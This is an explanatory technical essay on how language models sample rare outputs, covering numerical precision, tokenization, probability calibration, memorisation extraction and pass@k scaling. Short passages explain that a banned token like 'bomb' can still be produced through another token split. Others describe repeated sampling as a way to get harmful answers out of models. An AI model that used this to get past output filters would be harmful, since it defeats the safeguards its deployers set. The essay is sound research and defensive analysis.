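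The random draw can also make some tokens impossible to produce. A system can draw a token by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals as wide as the tokens' probabilities and picking the token whose interval contains a random number. If the random numbers are multiples of 2⁻²⁴, they lie about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ has an interval about 60 times narrower than that gap. Usually none of the possible random numbers falls inside the interval, so the system can't draw the token. If one does, the token is about 60 times too likely.

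Another method, the Gumbel-max trick, adds random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. In theory the noise can be arbitrarily large, which gives every token a chance of being picked. But the largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so the noise can't exceed 16.64. With 64-bit numbers the maximum is 36.74.

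*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this cap distorted research results. Masked diffusion models, which are not autoregressive, start from a text made entirely of blanks and fill these in over many steps, in any order. The entropy of the tokens in the generated texts, a measure of their variety, was 5.17 with 32-bit draws and 5.66 with 64-bit draws. When the researchers used 64-bit draws but imposed the 32-bit cap, the entropy fell to 5.12, which points to the cap as the cause.

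Zheng and colleagues also proved that the cap shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, much as lowering the temperature does. The less varied texts were easier for another language model to predict. Earlier studies had used this kind of predictability to argue that masked diffusion models write better than autoregressive ones.

The number of steps helps explain why these models are so sensitive. In a run of 2,048 steps with the default schedule, the first step fills any given blank with a probability of 1/2,048. A word with a one in 10,000 chance of going into that blank then has a chance of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ at that step, close to the limit of a 32-bit draw. An autoregressive model makes one draw per token, so it doesn't split probabilities across steps. Zheng and colleagues found no notable numerical problems in token-by-token generation with 32-bit draws. Their finding doesn't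 rule out errors for individual tokens with probabilities near one in a billion, because such tokens hardly affect averages like entropy.

### How many outputs can a seed reach?

Computers usually generate random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, called the seed. If a system chooses a new 64-bit seed for each answer and everything else is deterministic, each prompt has at most 2⁶⁴ possible outputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At 2 bits of entropy per token, there are about 2²⁰⁰ typical 100-token answers, so the system can produce at most about one in 10⁴¹ of them.

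The limit excludes nearly every individual text but hardly any behaviour that matters. If the seeds act like independent draws, about 18 trillion of them lead to an event with a probability of one in a million. An event is likely to have no seed only if its probability is below about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. A developer also cannot choose which texts to exclude, and adding a single space to the prompt changes which outputs are reachable.

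The rest of the system is often not deterministic either. Khanbayov and Kurban ran their experiments one request at a time because the logits shift slightly with batch size, the number of requests a computer processes together. On a busy server, the same prompt and seed can therefore give different outputs.

### One text, many spellings

Truncation, masks and rounding all act on tokens, so a system is unable to produce a text only if every way of splitting that text into tokens includes a token the system has removed.

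The number of spellings grows exponentially with the length of the text. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate that their abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ spellings in Llama 2's vocabulary. They prove that computing the exact sum of the probabilities of all the spellings is #P-hard, so no known method stays fast as texts get longer.

They estimated the sum instead. They sampled spellings of a given text from the model, using a mask that allowed only tokens matching the text, and then weighted the samples to correct for the mask. The estimated total was never meaningfully higher than the probability of the standard spelling alone, so for ordinary text that probability is usually a good approximation of the total.

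A probability calculated from the standard tokenization alone can be far too low for unusual words. In Gemma, the standard tokenization of "tongueless" has 47.4% of the word's probability, while another has 51.8%. For the string "Hypnopaturist", the standard tokenization has only 0.04% and another has 99.48%, so the calculation would make the string look about 2,500 times rarer than it is. Searches for rare outputs are likely to come across strings like this.

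Models also commonly generate nonstandard spellings. Geh and colleagues found that the share of outputs in wholly standard spelling falls as outputs get longer. When Vieira and colleagues restricted a model to standard spellings and corrected for warping, the log loss on real text fell by −log₂ Z bits, where Z is the probability that an unprompted output is entirely in standard spelling. The loss fell by 1.4 bits for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which implies that Z is about 38%. It fell by 0.8 to 0.9 bits for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, which implies about 55%.

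These results are consistent because one nonstandard token makes a whole output count as nonstandard. If each token had a 0.5% chance of departing from the standard spelling, only 37% of 200-token outputs would be standard. The departures are unevenly spread. Geh and colleagues found that most of the nonstandard outputs were not in English, and many were computer code or used special characters.

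Newer work has looked mainly at nonstandard tokenizations in prompts. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that language models handle them well, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that this varies between languages. An autoregressive model reads its own output as it generates, so one nonstandard tokenization in an answer need not disrupt the rest.

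Banning a token therefore doesn't ban the word, which matters for safety. If a developer masks the single token for "bomb", the model can still write the word as "b" followed by "omb". Similarly, Vieira and colleagues' mask gives every nonstandard token spelling a probability of zero without making any text impossible. A filter that checks the decoded characters catches a banned word however it is split into tokens, but it doesn't catch a paraphrase.

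## How far can the model's very small probabilities be trusted?

If a model gives an answer a probability of one in a million, plain sampling will produce that answer about once in a million attempts. Rounding aside, this is true by definition, because the sampling program draws from those probabilities. The number can also be read as an estimate of how often people writing in the same situation would produce the answer. Training pushes the model towards matching that frequency but doesn't guarantee it, and for very small probabilities the estimate can be badly wrong.

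Errors of this kind are hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability of a sentence. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) say it isn't entirely clear what a "true" distribution of language means, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in.

### Testing models against a known source

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, replaced natural language with an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. To create it, they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and sampled from it at temperature 0.85. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language. For 500,000 fresh sentences, they compared each new model's probability with the true probability under the source model.

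The new models gave most of these sentences too low a probability. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average of log(true probability / model probability) over sentences drawn from the source is the KL divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. This doesn't determine which sentences are underestimated most, but here the shortfall was larger for rarer ones. Rare sentences tend to be long, so small errors at each token could have added up. To check this, LeBrun and colleagues multiplied the average error per token by the length of the sentence, and found that the actual errors on long sentences were larger than this estimate.

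When the researchers trained models on 30 million sentences without repeating any batch, the errors in the models' probabilities shrank at first and then levelled off. In another test, after about five passes through the training sentences, one model gave those sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, however rare they were, but its probabilities for unseen sentences were still too low.

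The missing probability didn't go to the most common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model gave the heavily edited versions more probability than the source did, and it did the same for strings of random tokens. Their examples of rare text include a sensible sentence about a pond full of Diet Coke, which probably nobody had written before, and a jumble of English words and word fragments. A model with these errors gives too little probability to sentences like the first and too much to strings like the second.

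These models were small, and the source was a GPT-2, which probably has less structure than a human language. LeBrun and colleagues expect that using this source made the task easier, because the new transformers had the same design. The error may therefore have the same direction for natural language, but its size in a current model could be quite different.

### The unreliable tail

Plain sampling from the same family of models often produced incoherent text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens whose individual probabilities are low but whose combined probability is too high. They had GPT-2 Large continue web pages for up to 200 tokens and measured the perplexity of the continuations under the same model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −ln p per token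 and, like the branching factor, can be read as a number of equally likely options.

Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, and plain samples from the model had 22.73. The two figures would agree if the model had matched the human distribution. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gap to a feedback effect, in which an unlikely token creates an unusual context that makes the model's later predictions worse. One sample about stranded whales went on to describe the migration of a creature called the "umidauda".

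This can happen even if the tail is not too heavy at any single step. Top-p at 0.9 leaves out at most 10% of a model's probability, and Garcés Arias and colleagues found that it would remove a similar share of human-written tokens, 8.0%. So people use the tail about as often as those models predict, at least after a human-written beginning. The problem may be more which unlikely tokens get the probability, and what happens after the model has drawn a wrong one.

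Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offer a simple account of where the wrong tokens come from. They treat the model's distribution at each step as a mixture:

model = λ · (true distribution) + (1 − λ) · (nearly uniform distribution)

Here λ is close to 1, and the nearly uniform part acts as the smoothing that older n-gram models needed. The log loss favours such smoothing unless the model can identify exactly which tokens are impossible in each context. Developers also often train a model on each document only once, so every training step uses text the model hasn't seen.

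Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the smoothing part holds 1% of the probability. Each token then gets 0.01/50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁷, from smoothing, whether it makes sense or not. If the model gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁴, 99.8% of that comes from the true distribution. If it gives a token 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, about 91% of that is smoothing, and you can learn almost nothing from it about how often people would use the word there.

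Hewitt and colleagues call the mixture an idealised assumption. They illustrate it with a model that is such a mixture, an n-gram model with a four-word history and uniform smoothing. The model generates locally sensible text until it samples a word that the training counts don't support. The new four-word history never occurred in training, so the model draws the next word from the uniform distribution alone, and the text turns into nonsense.

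### How small errors add up

Suppose the model gives bad tokens the same small total probability ε at every step. The earlier formula for at least one hit in 200 draws then gives the chance that a 200-token text contains at least one bad token.

| Bad probability per token | Chance of a bad token in 200 | Expected number of bad tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | 63% | 1 |
| 1% | 87% | 2 |
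| 2% | 98% | 4 |

The table is based on the assumption that a bad token doesn't make later ones more likely. Suppose instead that ε is 0.5% until the first bad token and 5% from then on. The first bad token appears within the 200-token limit 63% of the time, and, averaged over all outputs, 73 of the 200 tokens come after it. The expected number of bad tokens is then 0.63 + 0.05 × 73, or about 4.3 instead of 1.

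This problem shrinks slowly as models get larger. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of each model's own text with its log loss on human text, much as Holtzman and colleagues had done. They used base models, which have not been trained as assistants, with up to 72 billion parameters. From the beginning of a passage to the end, the log loss on human text stayed about level or fell slightly, while the entropy of generated text kept rising. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the average scaling exponent was −0.05, which means that a tenfold increase in model size reduces the gap by only about 11%. For computer code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase roughly halves the gap.

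Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model that goes off course whenever it writes a token it saw only once in training. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of writing such a token is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For code, α was about 1.5, so ten times more data would cut the chance by a factor of 2.2. For ordinary text, α was close to 1, which puts the exponent close to zero. More data would then barely reduce the chance, because larger collections of text keep adding new words that occur only once. The researchers had just three datasets and say that the link needs testing on more.

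This evidence comes from much larger models than LeBrun and colleagues used, but it concerns averages and doesn't compare the models' probabilities for individual sentences with the true ones. It also comes from base models, while most people use assistants. Cao and colleagues found that training on instructions lowered the entropy and raised the log loss on human text, and that in the largest models the entropy ended up below the log loss. An assistant's probabilities can therefore be wrong in the opposite direction, too high for the wordings it produces most often and too low for the other things a person might write.

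### Errors from the shape of the output layer

Smoothing would spread errors almost evenly over the vocabulary. Finlayson and colleagues describe another source of error, the softmax bottleneck, which can put a large probability on one particular wrong token. A model has far more tokens than dimensions, so it can't produce every possible distribution over the vocabulary.

The earlier example of three tokens with logits −h, 0 and h, where h is the hidden state, shows this effect. Suppose that in some context the two outer tokens each have a true probability of one half and the middle one never occurs. Moving h away from 0 favours one outer token at the expense of the other, so the log loss is lowest at h = 0, where all three tokens get a probability of one third. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore give that probability to a token that never occurs. Real models have hidden states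 with thousands of dimensions, so their errors from this source should be much smaller.

Finlayson and colleagues also prove that truncation can remove every impossible token, meaning one whose true probability is zero, if there is a known limit on how far the model underestimates any token's probability. For example, suppose the model always gives each token at least 99% of its true probability. The same then holds for the combined probability of all the other tokens, so the model can overestimate a single token by at most 0.01. Dropping every token to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 or less therefore removes all the impossible ones. In general, if the model's value of ln p is too low by at most δ, the safe threshold is 1 − exp(−δ).

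This helps explain why truncation works, but at the thresholds people use, the guarantee depends on a strict assumption. Hewitt and colleagues mention 0.0003 as an example of a fixed cutoff. We can be certain that this cutoff removes every impossible token only if we know that the model never underestimates a token's probability by more than 0.03%. A higher threshold is safer but removes more words that people do use.

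No threshold can help with the three-token example, since all three probabilities are equal. Finlayson and colleagues instead use the token vectors to find every true distribution that could have led a perfectly trained model to its output. Their method keeps a token only if all of these distributions give it a positive probability. In the example, these are the distributions in which the two outer tokens are equally likely. If we also assume the model underestimates no token by more than a factor of 2, the middle token's true probability can't exceed two thirds, so both outer tokens must be possible. The middle token's true probability could still be zero, so the method drops it. In pilot experiments, the method did better than thresholds when the settings were strict enough to be close to greedy decoding.

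### When the most probable output is nothing at all

A model's highest probabilities can be misleading too. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) looked for the single most probable output of an English-to-German translation model. The usual method, beam search, keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step, so it can miss the best one. They wrote an exact search that abandons a partial translation only when it is already less probable than a complete one the search has found. This is safe because adding tokens can only lower a text's probability.

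They ran it on 2,169 sentences. The table gives the results, scored with BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation.

| Search method | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was the empty string for more than half of the sentences, and for nearly all source sentences longer than 40 tokens. In three other models, the overall share was between 25.8% and 47.7%. Beam search gave good translations only because it failed to find the most probable ones.

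An empty string can be more probable than a good translation. If the translation has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, its total probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. If the end token has a probability of one in 100,000 at the first step, the empty string is more than ten times as probable. Forbidding very short outputs doesn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still far too short.

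Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that the mode, the most probable output, is a poor basis for judging a model. They drew 1,000 plain samples per sentence from models that translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On sentences held out from the training data, the distinct sampled translations covered on average between 16% and 58% of the probability, depending on the language pair. On Sinhala and Nepali test sentences from other sources, they covered less than 1%. Eikema and Aziz call the mode "essentially arbitrary" because the probability is spread so thinly. The plain samples matched human translations reasonably well in length and word choice, and better than beam search did. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is inadequate but looks beyond its low probability for what makes it bad.

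The empty string was rare in the samples. It appeared at least once in 1,000 draws for between 7.2% and 29.1% of the held-out sentences, and for those sentences it appeared 1.2 times on average. This is roughly one empty translation in every 3,000 to 12,000 draws. Eikema and Aziz are right that we can learn little from this about the typical translation. But a human translator would practically never return an empty translation, so the probability is still much too high as an estimate of what people would write. A service that translated a million sentences by plain sampling would return about 80 to 350 blanks.

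### What this means for a search

A search for the most probable text tends to find empty or repetitive text. Beam search on GPT-2 Large produced text with a perplexity of 1.48, far below the 12.38 of human writing, and much of it was repetition. When the search kept 64 or more candidates, the most probable continuation was usually to stop immediately, as in translation. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that larger models won't remove the gap between probable and good text, because people avoid stating the obvious and keep choosing words that are hard to predict.

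Looking for improbable text is no better as a shortcut, since most of what it finds will be gibberish. Once a judge has picked out the behaviour of interest, the probability is needed only to work out how often plain sampling would produce it. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the probability reflects real language or is an artefact of training.

The artefact does affect which rare behaviours to expect. In the smoothing example, every token had a probability of at least 2 × 10⁻⁷. If a harmful answer needed 20 specific tokens and each got its probability from smoothing alone, the answer's probability would be about 10⁻¹³⁴, too low for anyone ever to observe it. But if only the first word depends on smoothing, such as "Sure" in place of a refusal, and the model has learned how such an answer continues, the whole behaviour could have a probability of nearly one in five million.

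## How many samples does a rare output take?

If a harmful answer has a probability of one in five million, plain sampling needs five million attempts on average to produce it. But anyone who already has the exact text can calculate its probability without sampling. Sampling is necessary when people don't know the text in advance and can only recognise it when they see it.

### Scoring a text without sampling it

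A transformer computes a distribution over the next token at every position in its input. To score a known text, a program feeds it to the model after the prompt, looks up the probability of the token that comes next at each position, and adds up the logarithms. The sum is the exact log probability of that token sequence, and computing it takes one pass through the model. Producing the same text by sampling takes an average of 1/p attempts, where p is the probability of the text, and each attempt takes one pass per token.

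Solving the earlier formula for at least one hit gives the number of attempts n needed for a chosen chance P of producing the text:

n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 0.69/p for an even chance and 2.3/p for a 90% chance.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* to measure how much training data a model can reproduce. The usual test gives the model the beginning of a training document and checks whether greedy decoding continues it word for word. This can miss text that the model often produces when sampled. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B matched the original for 36 tokens under greedy decoding, then diverged because the correct next token ranked second. With top-k sampling at k = 40, the full 50-token original had a probability of 16.2%, so it would appear about once in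 six attempts.

The researchers then took 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data, and scored the second 50 tokens of each email given the first 50. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of these continuations with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 3.07% with the 12-billion model. With top-k sampling and enough attempts, the shares peaked at 9.04% and 16.07%. But greedy decoding overstates the risk when someone can make only a few attempts. With the smaller model, sampling needed more than 17 attempts before the number of continuations with an even chance of appearing matched the number that greedy decoding had reproduced.

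These maximums exist only because top-k gives some continuations zero probability. Under plain sampling, every continuation would count as extractable after enough attempts, whether or not the model had memorised it.

When n is large, a model could produce a text by chance rather than because it memorised it. To check this, Hayes and colleagues scored 10,000 emails that the 2.8-billion-parameter model was not trained on. With 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition to models that fill in blanks, multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens at the steps where the model fills them in.

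### A memorised book and an unseen one

An average over a training set can hide the complete memorisation of a single work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 open models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability of the second 50 tokens given the first 50, again with top-k at 40. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which is a demanding threshold because it requires an average probability of about 87% per correct token.

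The table uses even stricter thresholds. It shows how much of each book lay within a 50-token continuation whose probability reached the threshold.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
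| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

All three models had trained on the same collection of nearly 200,000 books, which includes both of these. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from that collection.

Cooper and colleagues also recovered a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", used beam search, and kept feeding the output back in as the new prompt. They intervened only at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop, by having their program insert the next chapter heading.

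Prompt length matters for less thoroughly memorised books. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B reached the 0.1% threshold on about 12.5% of the text with 50-token prompts and on nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Unseen text has far lower probabilities. The researchers tested a novel published after the model's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and well-known quotations, none of its roughly 62,000 passages had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵. With prompts of 200 tokens or more, one passage reached 10⁻¹⁶. Sampling would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ tokens to produce a 50-token passage with that probability, which is roughly 40 years of output at the 10¹⁵ tokens a month that Google reported for Gemini.

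An exact score covers only one wording, but a copy with one word changed could matter just as much to a copyright owner. The score is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of a usable copy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has about 1.6 million variants that differ in one token and more than a trillion that differ in two. Hayes and colleagues define a version of their measure that includes near copies, but warn that it can require a lot of computation.

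The number of attempts also depends on the decoding rule. Cooper and colleagues report that sampling needs about a thousand attempts to produce an exact copy of a passage at the 0.1% threshold, while other rules, such as beam search, can often produce a near copy in one attempt.

### Counting successes with a checker

An unsolved programming problem has no known solution whose probability can be computed. Many different programs may be correct, and people recognise one by testing it. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples solves the problem. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

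The value of p has to be estimated from samples. Suppose that C out of N samples are correct. Putting C/N into the formula in place of p gives a result that is too low on average for k above 1. The reason is that the curve flattens as p rises, so an overestimate of p adds less to the result than an equal underestimate takes away. Chen and colleagues introduced an unbiased estimator in 2021:

estimated pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

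"N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k of the N samples, and "N − C choose k" is the number of ways to pick k that are all wrong. The estimate is therefore the share of all groups of k samples that contain at least one correct sample. Each group is a set of k independent draws, so the estimate is right on average. With 10 samples, one of them correct, and k = 5, half of the groups include the correct sample and the estimate is 0.5. Putting C/N = 0.1 into the formula instead gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

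The estimator needs at least k samples per task, and it becomes crude when k is close to N. At k = N, a task scores 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 otherwise. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used this estimator in *Large Language Monkeys* to study how much repeated sampling could improve the models of the time.

| Model | Tasks | One sample | Many samples |
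|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Real software issues | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma 2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia 160M | Maths problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| Eight Pythia models | Programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

On the software issues, the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt per issue, so many samples from a weaker model beat a single sample from a stronger system. The zeros in the last row are consistent with full support, because 10,000 samples will nearly always miss a success that has a one-in-a-million chance per sample.

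The result for Pythia 160M may overstate the model's ability, because the test checked only the final answer, which a model can get right by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers that Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, had written for school maths problems. The reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 had sound reasoning, and three of the other four were for a problem with a mistake in the answer key. They did not report a similar check for Pythia.

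A high pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the correct sample. On harder maths problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44% for Llama 3 8B. When the final answer was chosen by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples will hardly ever win a majority vote.

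Even automatic tests can be wrong. Brown and colleagues had known correct programs for 122 contest problems, and the tests for 35 of those problems rejected at least one correct program.

Researchers also use repeated sampling to compare models before and after reinforcement learning and to find harmful answers that single samples miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did the latter in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

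### Why the average improves so slowly

Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the average pass rate often falls roughly as a power of k. Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 when they repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests. This is puzzling because the chance of failing a single task in all k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues confirmed the exponential decline for individual maths problems and harmful prompts in both sets of data. They showed that the power law comes from averaging over tasks that vary widely in difficulty.

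To derive it, let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across the tasks. The mean failure rate after k samples is

F(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp

For large k, the factor (1 − p)ᵏ is close to exp(−kp) when p is small, and it is negligible when p is much larger than 1/k. So only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) is approximately c · p^(b−1) there, for some positive constants b and c. Extending the integral to infinity adds almost nothing, which gives

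F(k) ≈ c ∫₀^∞ p^(b−1) exp(−kp) dp

Now substitute u = kp. Then p^(b−1) becomes u^(b−1) / k^(b−1), and dp becomes du/k, so

F(k) ≈ c · k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) exp(−u) du = c · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

The remaining integral doesn't depend on k and equals Γ(b), the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Schaeffer and colleagues state the result for the negative logarithm of the average pass rate, which nearly equals the mean failure rate when failures are rare. They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires a density of this form near zero.

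For example, let f(p) = 1/(2√p), so b and c are both ½. The average success probability is one third, and the mean failure rate is about 0.886/√k. The table compares this mix of tasks with a single task whose success probability is one third.

| Samples k | Failure on the single task | Mean failure over the mix | Power-law formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.270 | 0.280 |
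| 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0883 | 0.0886 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁶¹ | 0.00886 | 0.00886 |

Reducing the mean failure rate tenfold takes 10^(1/b) times as many samples, or 100 times as many when b = 1/2. The easy tasks are solved early, so those still unsolved after k samples have an average success probability of only about b/k per sample. After 10,000 samples per task, the next sample on an unsolved task has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of solving it.

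One exception in Hughes and colleagues' data is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, whose failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every harmful prompt succeeded within the sampling limit, so there was no build-up of prompts with success probabilities near zero. On any fixed benchmark, the power law must also eventually end, because the average failure rate falls exponentially once k is far above 1/p for the hardest task.

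Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers help create the pattern by choosing tasks of varying difficulty. They also suspect selection bias, because researchers pay more attention to data that follow a neat law. The exponent b therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as the model.

### Predicting many samples from a few

The simplest way to predict pass@k at large k is to plot it for small k on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. The estimates at different k come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some estimates are much noisier than others. The slope at small k can also differ from the slope at large k.

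Suppose the true mean failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. The first term dominates at small k, where most of the improvement comes from easier tasks. A straight line through the failure rates at k = 1 and k = 10 on a log-log plot predicts a failure rate of about 0.012% at k = 10,000. The true rate is 0.41%, more than 30 times higher, because the second term makes up most of the failure rate at that k.

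A better approach is to estimate how the success probabilities are distributed and calculate pass@k from that. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on artificial data with a known exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of the fitted line's. But Kazdan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that the fitting procedure put too much weight on very hard tasks and so predicted pass rates that were too low.

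Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of densities between 0 and 1. Near zero its density is proportional to p^(α−1), where the parameter α plays the role of b. They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes and attempts most likely. Ten failures in a row have a 60% chance if p is 5%, and are almost certain if p is one in a million. The fit takes both possibilities into account, so it doesn't treat a task with no successes as impossible.

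They also direct more samples to the harder tasks by giving each new sample to the task with the fewest successes so far, or the fewest attempts if there is a tie. Easy tasks need few samples because success on them is practically certain at large k.

Tests of the method used existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks in three sets: programming contests, maths problems and harmful requests. From an average of 1 to 100 attempts per task, the method predicted pass rates for up to 1,000 attempts. Its predictions were the closest to the measured rates across models and datasets, while the straight-line method often predicted pass rates above 100%. The tests on real data couldn't isolate the benefit of the sampling rule, but in simulations the rule helped a great deal when a few tasks were much harder than the rest.

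The method assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from their failures. Kazdan and colleagues also had too few samples to check success probabilities below one in 10,000. A hundred failures in a row are almost as likely when p is 10⁻⁵ as when it is 10⁻¹⁵, so predictions for very large k depend on the beta distribution having the right shape where there are no data to check it.

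### Can a model with full support output anything?

Brown and colleagues note that a model with full support would solve every problem given unlimited samples. Typing at random would too, provided a solution exists. A model improves on random typing by giving the right text a higher probability, which it can do only if it has some information about that text.

A random key shows what happens without any information. Suppose someone draws a 128-bit key uniformly at random, and neither the model's weights nor the prompt contain any information about it. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. Let q(x) be the probability that the model answers with key x. Each attempt gives at most one key, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. The chance that one attempt matches the key, averaged over all the keys that could have been drawn, is

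Σ 2⁻¹²⁸ · q(x) = 2⁻¹²⁸ · Σ q(x) ≤ 2⁻¹²⁸

A larger or better-trained model can't improve on this limit. It may assign more probability to certain keys, such as one made entirely of zeros, but only by assigning less to others.

Favouring some keys makes the average wait longer. Suppose there are two possible keys, equally likely, and the model guesses one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The average chance of a match on each attempt is still one half. But the expected number of attempts is 1/0.9 for the first key and 1/0.1 for the second, an average of about 5.6. If the model guessed both keys with equal probability, the average would be 2. For the 128-bit key, the average wait is at least 2¹²⁸ attempts. A service that wrote only keys, at 32 tokens each and 10¹⁵ tokens a month, would need about 10²⁵ months.

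The argument fails if the model or its prompt contains information about the key. A model that has memorised a key from its training data can give it a probability close to 1, as Llama 3.1 70B does for parts of *Harry Potter*. If the prompt includes a file encrypted with the key, the file may be enough to determine the key in principle, and the key is then safe only because the calculation is too hard.

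The unseen novel is an intermediate case. Drawing 50 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000, about the size of Llama 3's, would produce a particular passage with a probability of about 10⁻²⁵⁵. The model gave the most predictable passage in the novel a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. What it had learned about English raised the probability by a factor of about 10²³⁹, but the passage would still be very unlikely to appear through sampling.

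The same comparison applies to a proof that nobody has found yet. Suppose the proof is 1,000 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The table shows how the expected number of attempts depends on the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives the correct tokens.

| Average probability per token | Probability of the proof | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (random typing) | 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ |
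| 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | 10³⁰¹ |
| 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 23,000 |

The search is still hopeless at an average of 0.5, even though the model improves on random typing by a factor of about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, but it is feasible at 0.99. The table is for one exact proof. A theorem can have many proofs, each in many wordings, so the chance of finding any valid proof can be much higher.

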